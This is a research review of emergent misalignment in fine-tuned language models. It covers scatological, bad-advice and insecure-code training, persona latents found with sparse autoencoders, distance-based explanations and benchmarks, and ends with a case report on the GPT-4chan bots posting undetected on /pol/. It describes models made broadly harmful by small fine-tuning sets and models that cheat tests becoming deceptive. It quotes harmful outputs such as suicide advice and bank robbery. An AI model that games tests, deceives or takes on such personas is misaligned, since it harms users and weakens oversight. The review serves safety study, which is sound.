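Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, tested another kind of crude text by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on just 200 questions with correct answers on a scatological theme. For example, a farmer who wants better crops might spread manure. Anthropic's Claude wrote the answers, and a separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. Bostock then collected 200 answers from the fine-tuned model to each of the eight standard questions.

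Harmful answers were rare but much more common than in the original model. Some had nothing to do with excrement, including one that encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. Bostock then trained a comparison model on the same questions with normal answers, and it produced far fewer harmful answers.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Bostock points out, because the scatological training had to change the model more. The loss started at about 6 on the scatological answers and 3 on the normal ones, and ended at about 1 in both runs. A loss of 6 means that the model gave a typical correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for a loss of 3. Any sufficiently strange answers might have had the same effect. However, a reader of the post rewrote the answers in mystical language about the oneness of all things. These started at a loss of about 7, but the resulting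 model was less misaligned than Bostock's scatological one, which suggests that strangeness alone isn't enough.

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 of 1,039 coherent answers (4.5%) counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on scatological preferences, compared with 54 of 918 (5.9%) after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, which are neither crude nor harmful. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, commented on Bostock's post that even harmless fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions. If that holds for the models in this paper, the scatological fine-tuning added about three percentage points, and crudeness wasn't necessary for an increase of that size. Some of the scatological increase could also come from a judge that marks down crude language.

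### Harmful advice in polite words

Politely worded harmful advice has a much clearer effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They defined misalignment more strictly than the original study did. An answer counted only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so merely wishing for more power didn't count.

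Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong health advice with correct advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment, but the coding data had to be 75% insecure.

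A filter for abusive language would have let nearly all of this training data through. Removing insults from a fine-tuning set therefore does little to prevent emergent misalignment, and leaving in some swearing may not add much risk.

Tone may matter in another way, though. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the tokens that cause emergent misalignment. They scored each token in the training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, then fine-tuned a fresh model with the highest-scoring tokens left out of the loss. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal share of random tokens made no difference. The Llama results suggest that the harm comes more from how confidently the answers state flawed claims than from their subject vocabulary.

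Training a model to have an unfriendly manner seems fairly safe if the text has no bad content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports no change in reliability after fine-tuning for a cold style, meaning direct, concise and neutral. This style is far from hostile, but the result suggests that a model can lose its pleasant manner and remain as accurate.

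### A model trained to answer everything

OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o is closer to deliberate training on abuse. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the model's instruction-tuning data, then trained it with reinforcement learning to answer every request. The model learned to supply cruel insults on request, and instructions for self-harm and dangerous or illegal activities.

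Wang and colleagues classified 7% of this model's answers as misaligned before any further fine-tuning. In about half of those, the model responded to a user's harmless question about a personal problem by recommending suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the rest were reckless instructions for dangerous activities or unrequested lists of insults.

The helpful-only model sometimes produced insults when nothing in the request called for them. In principle, such a model should write abuse when asked, such as a bully's lines for a novelist, and otherwise behave normally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the helpful-only training itself caused the unrequested insults. But that training covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result doesn't show what training on insults alone would do.

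The 7% average also understates the problem. Four of the test's 44 questions come from vulnerable users. If the model recommended suicide only in reply to those four, it did so in nearly 40% of its answers to them.

Fine-tuning the helpful-only model on harmless, ordinary human-written answers or on code that cheats its tests raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level. The extra misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. Weakened refusals, which harmless tuning can cause in ordinary chat models, don't explain this well because the model had never had refusal training. Wang and colleagues did not investigate further and don't know whether other helpful-only models would react the same way.

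Wang and colleagues also used the helpful-only model to test whether safety tuning protects against emergent misalignment. Safety tuning made no meaningful difference in supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice, but in reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-tuned one. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it has written itself.

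### Bad examples written by people

Language models wrote most of the training data in these experiments, but people write most hostile text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary, safety-tuned GPT-4o on three human-written sets of bad examples: insecure code from public projects, wrong answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 general questions and answers that were broken (by referring to a missing graph, for instance) or violated OpenAI's content policy.

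Some models gave misaligned answers within five to ten training steps, but they were also becoming incoherent. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that exceeded a limit on incoherence, misalignment was under 1% for every dataset. The bad examples did only slightly more harm than good human-written ones, and not consistently.

The misaligned answers were also milder. One model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to ask politely, put up a sign and, if that failed, urinate on the user's own lawn every morning. Models were more coherent and less misaligned when GPT-4o had lightly reworded the human answers they trained on, often almost imperceptibly. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training harms a model much less when the model wrote the answers itself.

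The result is only weak evidence that human-written abuse is safe to train on. The third dataset mixes policy violations with broken questions, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the violations involved hate or harassment. The limit on incoherence also favours models that trained only briefly and so learned less from the data. Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human-written data might still cause emergent misalignment.

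### Reversing the damage

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the usual test. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, though 35 times four is 140.) The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

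The model repaired by retraining on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired by retraining on secure code. In a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original levels after 180 steps.

A later result suggests the recovery was less complete than it appeared. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. Diluting the bad data with good data had the same effect. Here again, training suppressed a behaviour without erasing it, this time through good examples.

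Even when no one has tried to repair the model, its behaviour depends on the prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the base model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If the same holds for abuse, a model fine-tuned on hostile forum threads should be most abusive in arguments that resemble those threads, and eight calm questions would be a poor test of that.

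Stopping fine-tuning earlier may avoid much of the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, although GPT-4o did too. The affected models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so the researchers could stop training between those two points.

### Whether pretraining can make a model resistant

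Developers might also hope to use pretraining to make a model less susceptible to bad fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the discussion of AI in their training text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

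The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, the one trained on filtered data 31%, the one trained on text about bad AI 51%, and the one trained on text about good AI 9%. The advantage of the good examples persisted after instruction tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%.

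After the same tuning, the model pretrained on text about bad AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues compare this with the 4chan experiments, in which the model pretrained on more toxic text was less toxic after DPO. This gives some support to the idea that bad examples in pretraining can make bad behaviour easier to remove later, though the documents about AI described misbehaving machines and were not themselves abusive.

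None of this made the models resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four on three datasets designed to cause emergent misalignment, and each dataset made every model misaligned. A model can therefore behave much better than another after normal training and still be just as vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

### One rate for eight behaviours

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark that replaces the single misalignment rate with eight measures, one of which is abusive text. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 models to test. The datasets include insecure code, wrong advice in several fields and malicious "evil" answers. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers.

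They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice gets no credit for "emergent" behaviour when it gives more of it. For each behaviour $b$, they compare the rate $r_b$ in the original model $M$ with the rate in the fine-tuned model $M'$:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

The score is the increase in a behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A rise from 60% of answers to 80% scores 0.5, and a rise from 0% to 20% scores 0.2. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

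| Model | Abusive text | Discrimination | Deception | Sycophancy | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
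| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B have similar means but quite different faults. Fine-tuning made the Gemma model much more deceptive and hardly more sycophantic, while the Qwen model changed less on deception and more on sycophancy. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected by its mean and by its score for abuse, but its deception score is higher than Qwen3-32B's. (Deception scores need some care, because the original models already deceived in 40% to 70% of cases.)

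Some effects of fine-tuning do not show up at all on the standard eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Fine-tuning on one set of wrong mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00 but a deception score of 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

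However, the old single-rate test works fairly well for abusive text. It accounts for 76% of the variation in abuse scores, compared with 28% for deception.

The average score for abusive text was 0.21 after harmful fine-tuning and almost exactly zero in the comparison models. Very little of the training data was abusive, so training on harmful but politely worded text can make a model willing to produce abuse. However, most of the 400 test items ask for insults or hate speech, or present a hateful statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They don't measure how often the model insults a user who has asked about something else.

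Domingues and colleagues used two judges, which agreed closely with each other on abusive text. Their agreement with a human was only moderate, at 0.51 and 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, based on about 22 answers per behaviour. The profanity experiment suggests that judges can share a bias, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

The ranking of the models is uncertain for other reasons too. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design in which LoRA modifies the attention blocks of only 16 of 64 layers. This may explain why the training had no apparent effect on it, so its score is weak evidence that newer models are immune.

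The benchmark also gives rough evidence on malicious training text, which doesn't appear to harm a model's performance much more than other bad content does. After fine-tuning on the evil answers, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points after fine-tuning on bad legal advice. Only the wrong mathematics answers lowered the score more than the evil answers did. The ability to follow instructions didn't fall at all after training on the evil answers.

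### Text that abuses the reader

Few controlled studies fine-tune a chat model on text that insults or threatens the person reading it. The profanity experiment deliberately excluded such text, and the helpful-only model learned to write insults among many other things. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on toxic documents, but they measured only the toxicity of its output, and GPT-2 had not been trained as a polite assistant, so it had no such behavior to lose.

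Datasets of malicious answers come closest to hostile or abusive text. For *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 play an evil assistant that wants to cause harm and suffering, and collected 6,000 answers each on health, careers and car maintenance. These answers are meant to hurt the reader, but they need not contain rude language.

*Open Character Training* (2025) compares two models' responses to a user who complained about a husband. GPT-4o trained on insecure code recommended hiring a hitman. A Llama model trained to have a malicious character responded with sympathetic, leading questions that nudged the user towards ending the marriage. The second response may be more dangerous because it is more believable, and a toxicity classifier probably wouldn't flag it. Experiments on evil answers therefore show what happens when a model learns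 to harm its users, not when it learns to insult them.

Much of the material for the missing experiment may already exist. Screening for the profanity study rejected rewritten answers that swore at the reader and kept ones with similar facts and swearing but no insults. Fine-tuning one copy of a model on each set, and a third on the polite originals, would separate the effect of abuse from the effect of bad language. People would have to read the models' answers, because the judges used so far can't reliably tell a rude answer from a harmful one.

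## Why the behaviour spreads: evidence from inside fine-tuned models

GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank after fine-tuning on bad advice about cars. Researchers have two main explanations for why harmful behaviour spreads so far beyond the subject of the training data. One, the persona account, is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining, so the model also does other things such a character would do. The other, the distance account, is that the model generalises from its examples in the ordinary way, so it behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training prompts.

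Training a model on insults could also make it recommend crimes if the persona account is right, but under the distance account, the damage should appear mostly in conversations like those in the training data.

### How OpenAI compared the models

The main evidence for the persona account comes from Wang and colleagues, who looked inside the GPT-4o models they had trained on bad advice. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few recurring directions:

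$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the model's residual stream at one token, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction called a *latent*, and $a_i$ measures how active that latent is. This autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, but at most 64 could be active at any token. Because so few are active at once, a person can often tell what a latent represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

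Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model while it processed pretraining text, because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on the same 44 test prompts and averaged each latent's activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models (eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code), and kept the top 1,000.
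3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to its activations at every token. They kept the 40 latents that made its answers most misaligned.
4. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then chose the ten latents with the strongest effect.

The final ten latents cause misalignment, as expected, because the researchers selected for that effect. It is more informative to see what the ten represent and whether subtracting them also works in misaligned models.

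### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth by rise in activation. In web text it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a transcript of German airmen laughing about shooting at crowds.

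In chat data, the latent is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without morals. Its activation separates these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This is good evidence that the latent represents a type of character and not just offensive vocabulary.

Adding the latent to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil villain. Subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. This almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering is cruder than fine-tuning, and at the strengths needed to cause misalignment, some answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly.

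Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction. They include sarcastic bad advice, satire, sarcastic remarks by fictional characters and scathing reviews. Different latents cause different faults. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with the satire latent did. Obviously wrong training data tended to activate the sarcastic latents, and subtly wrong data activated one for understatement. No single latent reproduced the mixture of faults seen in any fine-tuned model, so "a character" is probably too simple a description of what fine-tuning strengthens.

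One experiment suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the latent, without training it, and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning works by lowering the loss, and activating this latent is one easy way to do that. The model then gets better at predicting bad car advice, but it also takes on the persona's other traits.

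After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes referred in its written reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT", a name from a well-known jailbreak. This fits the persona account, although written reasoning does not always show what determined a model's answer.

### A warning before the behaviour changes

The toxic persona latent can reveal a problem that the behavioural test misses. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

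A similar pattern appeared in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active than in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model was also more deceptive, so the latent's activity had indicated a real problem that the main test missed.

To use this warning, a developer needs to know which latents to watch. Wang and colleagues found theirs by testing for misbehaviour they already knew about. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcastic latents came between 45th and 73rd. A person reading through the top 100 could have noticed them, but would also have had to work out which ones mattered.

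The warning could also be false. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated misalignment latents. The chosen latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not reliably become misaligned.

### Evidence from open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using bad medical, legal and security advice. They chose about 30 latents per model from descriptions of what each represented, before testing any of them. About one in five caused misalignment when used to steer the model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

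As a check, the researchers steered each model with 50 latents picked at random from the 200 that had risen most after fine-tuning. In three of the models, average misalignment was between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random latents and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen latents. A latent's meaning therefore helped to predict whether it caused misalignment, but the size of its rise did not, which is a difficulty for any method that looks for sources of misalignment by ranking latents by how much they rose.

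They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful latents and found fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, first-person accounts of abuse, and mocking political commentary. This material is closer to hostile text than anything in OpenAI's training sets. Vetter and colleagues tried fine-tuning on it in two forms.

| Training data for Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
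|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, lightly cleaned | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written questions and answers based on such documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Model-written questions and answers based on random documents | 4.0% | not given here |

Vetter and colleagues describe the incoherence in the last two rows as comparable. The human-written documents mostly made the model's answers incoherent rather than malicious. Model-written answers on the same themes caused more misalignment, and the theme mattered, because answers based on random documents caused less than half as much. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that raw web text does this poorly because it doesn't look like an assistant's answer. They could not tell whether the format or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

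Results from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest the same thing. The bad examples they took from human writers barely activated the toxic persona latent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests more directly whether the character comes first. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four fields, including code, and these sets overlapped far more than would be expected by chance.

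Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so there was no bad behaviour to spread. Because Nadaf started from a finished chat model, the experiment can't show that the character came from pretraining.

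Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a variant in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. When they asked fine-tuned models to fill in questionnaires as various people, the answers became more extreme and less consistent. If training on abuse has this effect, a novelist might get a convincing bully from the model but find the other characters cruder too.

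### Measuring distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues (not the group that ran the 4chan experiments) argue that the idea of an evil persona explains little. They asked whether the original chat model's activations, recorded before any harmful fine-tuning, could predict which prompts would draw malicious answers afterwards.

They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, in a layer near the middle of the model. Averaging over all the training prompts gave a central point $\mu$. The distance of a test prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$ is

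$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. The distance is therefore 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested these and the original models on 822 real user requests that could plausibly draw a harmful answer. Another model scored each answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average score with its distance. In the fine-tuned models, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with the average rank correlation of −0.73 mentioned earlier. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

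The correlation is between group averages, which leave out much of the variation between single prompts. Li and colleagues also report the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In the three advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where closer prompts were not more open-ended.

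A bigger limitation is that this distance depends only on the prompts. If two copies of a model train on the same questions, one with harmful answers and one with good answers, every test prompt has the same distance for both. Yet in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, comparison models trained on good answers showed almost no misalignment. Distance can help predict which prompts a harmful model will misbehave on, but something about the answers must explain why it became harmful.

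### Whether there is a general direction for misalignment

Earlier researchers had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found this too, but only when the datasets had a similar format. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

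Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. The format of the training data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or code, the code version caused about half as much misalignment.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one evil character causes every case. They conflict less with OpenAI's findings than they seem to, since Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code produced the most unusual mixture of active latents and faults. But subtracting the toxic persona latent reduced misalignment in GPT-4o models trained on either code or advice, so the lack of a shared direction in Olmo may not hold for every model.

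Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with original models that they had told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and malice on 2,000 unfiltered user prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
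| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning gives a strong negative correlation in every model, and Li and colleagues conclude that it does something different from changing the model's persona. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. In Olmo, telling the model to be evil gave the same pattern as fine-tuning. An instruction to be evil also applies to every prompt, whereas a persona learned from examples might appear only in situations like those examples. OpenAI's latents separated misaligned models from normal ones better on prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour than on ordinary instructions, which suggests that the persona's strength depends on the prompt. The table is good evidence against a complete change of persona, but not against a persona that appears only on some prompts.

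Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the malice score by more than 50 points, and distance did not predict these changes. Li and colleagues predicted them moderately well with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, but this method requires fine-tuning the model first.

### How spread depends on the trait

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured spread without assuming either account. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, then compared the rate of that behaviour there with the rate in other fields. For each pair of fields, the results fell close to one line:

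$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the trained field would give them 31% of the time in the other field. If the rate in the trained field were 84%, the rate in the other field would be 50%.

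Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Training only the last few layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice, so less of it spread. Steering produced the most unsafe answers when applied to the middle layers. The persona account therefore has a gap, because the layers where a persona direction works best don't explain which layers training must change for the behaviour to spread.

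Unlike unsafe advice, sycophancy appeared in the other fields almost as often as in the trained one, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Hostility could behave like either. If it is mainly a manner of speaking, as flattery is, it might spread quickly to every subject.

### Predictions for a model trained on insults

Domingues and colleagues point out that the rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against each other. Abusive text is also a gap, since Wang and colleagues found their ten latents in models trained on wrong advice and insecure code. The main one is called "toxic persona" because of the web text that activates it, which does not mean that training on abuse also activates it. This latent is a direction in the residual stream of GPT-4o, and no one has linked it to the neurons that DPO changes in smaller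 models.

The persona account still yields a plausible prediction. OpenAI suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person would behave elsewhere. A person who excels at cruel insults might also encourage crime or self-harm, so a model trained on such insults should sometimes do so too, even in calm conversations. But the prediction depends on the character that the insults imply. The profanity experiment mostly produced a foul-mouthed but decent character, and training on friendly mockery might do the same. This makes the account hard to refute unless researchers state in advance which character they expect.

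The distance account predicts that a model trained on hostile forum threads will behave worst in similar arguments. It gives no particular reason to expect advice about robbing banks. Both accounts predict abuse in arguments, so testing the model only there would not distinguish between them.

An experiment could vary the prompts and the answers independently. Researchers would take one set of heated arguments and one of everyday requests, and write three answers to each prompt: a cruel insult, friendly mockery and a polite reply. They would fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each of the six combinations of prompt set and answer type. They would then test all six models on prompts ranging from very similar to the training data to very different from it, scoring insults separately from other harm such as criminal advice.

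If distance from the training prompts determines where the abuse appears, changing those prompts should move the abuse to different test prompts, and cruelty and mockery should fade with distance in much the same way. If character matters, the models trained on cruelty should give more criminal advice than those trained on mockery, even though both groups saw the same prompts and so have identical distances.

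The researchers could also subtract a toxic persona latent they had found beforehand in a model trained on bad advice. If the persona account is right, this would reduce both the insults and the criminal advice. If there is no general direction for misalignment, subtracting the latent might do nothing, or make the model worse as it did in Olmo. The open models that Vetter and colleagues used already have public sparse autoencoders, so the experiment wouldn't require access to a company's systems.

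Both accounts might be partly right. The persona latent could be most active on prompts close to the training data and fade with distance. Distance would then predict when the character appears, and the latent would explain what it does. Researchers could test this by recording the latent's activation on every test prompt and checking whether distance still predicts abuse among prompts where the latent is equally active.

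## Case reports: models built from forum posts and a public chatbot failure

Since 2022, hobbyists have fine-tuned models on posts from hostile forums and released them for anyone to download. They rarely train a comparison model and often say little about their data, so these cases are poor evidence about what caused the models' behavior. They do show what one person can build and what happened when the public interacted with some of these models.

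### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on the /pol/ archive that Papasavva and colleagues had published. According to his model card, *GPT-4chan* (the description released with the model), he followed GPT-J's standard fine-tuning guide and made one pass through three and a half years of posts. The Next Web reported that he also used the board's thread structure so that the model could reply to people the way a regular poster would.

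GPT-J is a base model with no safety tuning to undo, so Kilcher's case can't show how well such tuning withstands further training. It is good evidence, though, that imitating a hostile forum takes few resources. Vee (2022) points out in *Automated Trolling* that the model, the posts and the tools were all free to download.

Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling its users. He started with one bot and added nine more, and they made about 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the total at 30,000 posts over two such days, about a tenth of all posts on the board.

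Users noticed the flood of posts and started threads to work out who was behind it. Some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Others rejected the idea of a bot because the replies didn't sound like one. Users finally identified the bots by their frequent blank posts. Real users sometimes post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but couldn't add a picture.

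A bot can fool people on /pol/ fairly easily because most posts are short, everyone is anonymous, and a strange reply doesn't stand out much. Still, Kilcher found that the bots could coherently discuss events after 2019, which one might not expect from a model whose training data ended that year.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the bots' output was abusive. People who tried the model reported slurs in response to innocuous text, including an ordinary tweet. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, described the bots' output as 30,000 vile comments, but that count is probably too high. If the bots matched the 37% toxicity rate of the board's own posts, about 11,000 of the 30,000 would count as toxic, or somewhat more including coded abuse.

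### Release and access limits

Kilcher published a video about the project on June 3, 2022. He also put the trained model on Hugging Face and set up a website where anyone could use it, but he did not release the bots' code. According to Andrey Kurenkov's essay in The Gradient (2022), Hugging Face hurriedly built a feature that restricts who can download a model, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled downloads of the model altogether.

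By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. In the model card, Kilcher disclaims any connection with these copies but lists checksums for confirming that a copy is genuine. The block on the download page therefore made the model less convenient to get but could not remove the copies people already had.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that the company would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked. His colleague Lewis Tunstall wrote that Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing the model, but that the access controls weren't ready and the company should probably have asked him to wait. The accounts are compatible because Delangue was writing about the bots and Tunstall about making the model available for download.

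### The statement of condemnation and Kilcher's defence

On June 21, Liang and Reich (2022), a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. They objected that he had deceptively posted hateful text, without disclosing that a bot wrote it, on a board they linked to white-supremacist violence. The statement had 360 signatures by July 5.

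They did not object to training on abuse as such, and accepted in the statement that there could be a reasonable case for it, for example to detect toxic speech. The signatories include Papasavva and Zannettou, who had published the training data, and Gururangan, who had helped build RealToxicityPrompts. News coverage did not always make this position clear. AI Business, in *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, reported that researchers were condemning the model's creation. Even Oakden-Rayner, perhaps Kilcher's most prominent critic, wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". She objected that he had experimented on people without their consent, and on a site with many underage users. Kilcher worked outside any institution, as Vee notes, so no ethics board had to approve the project.

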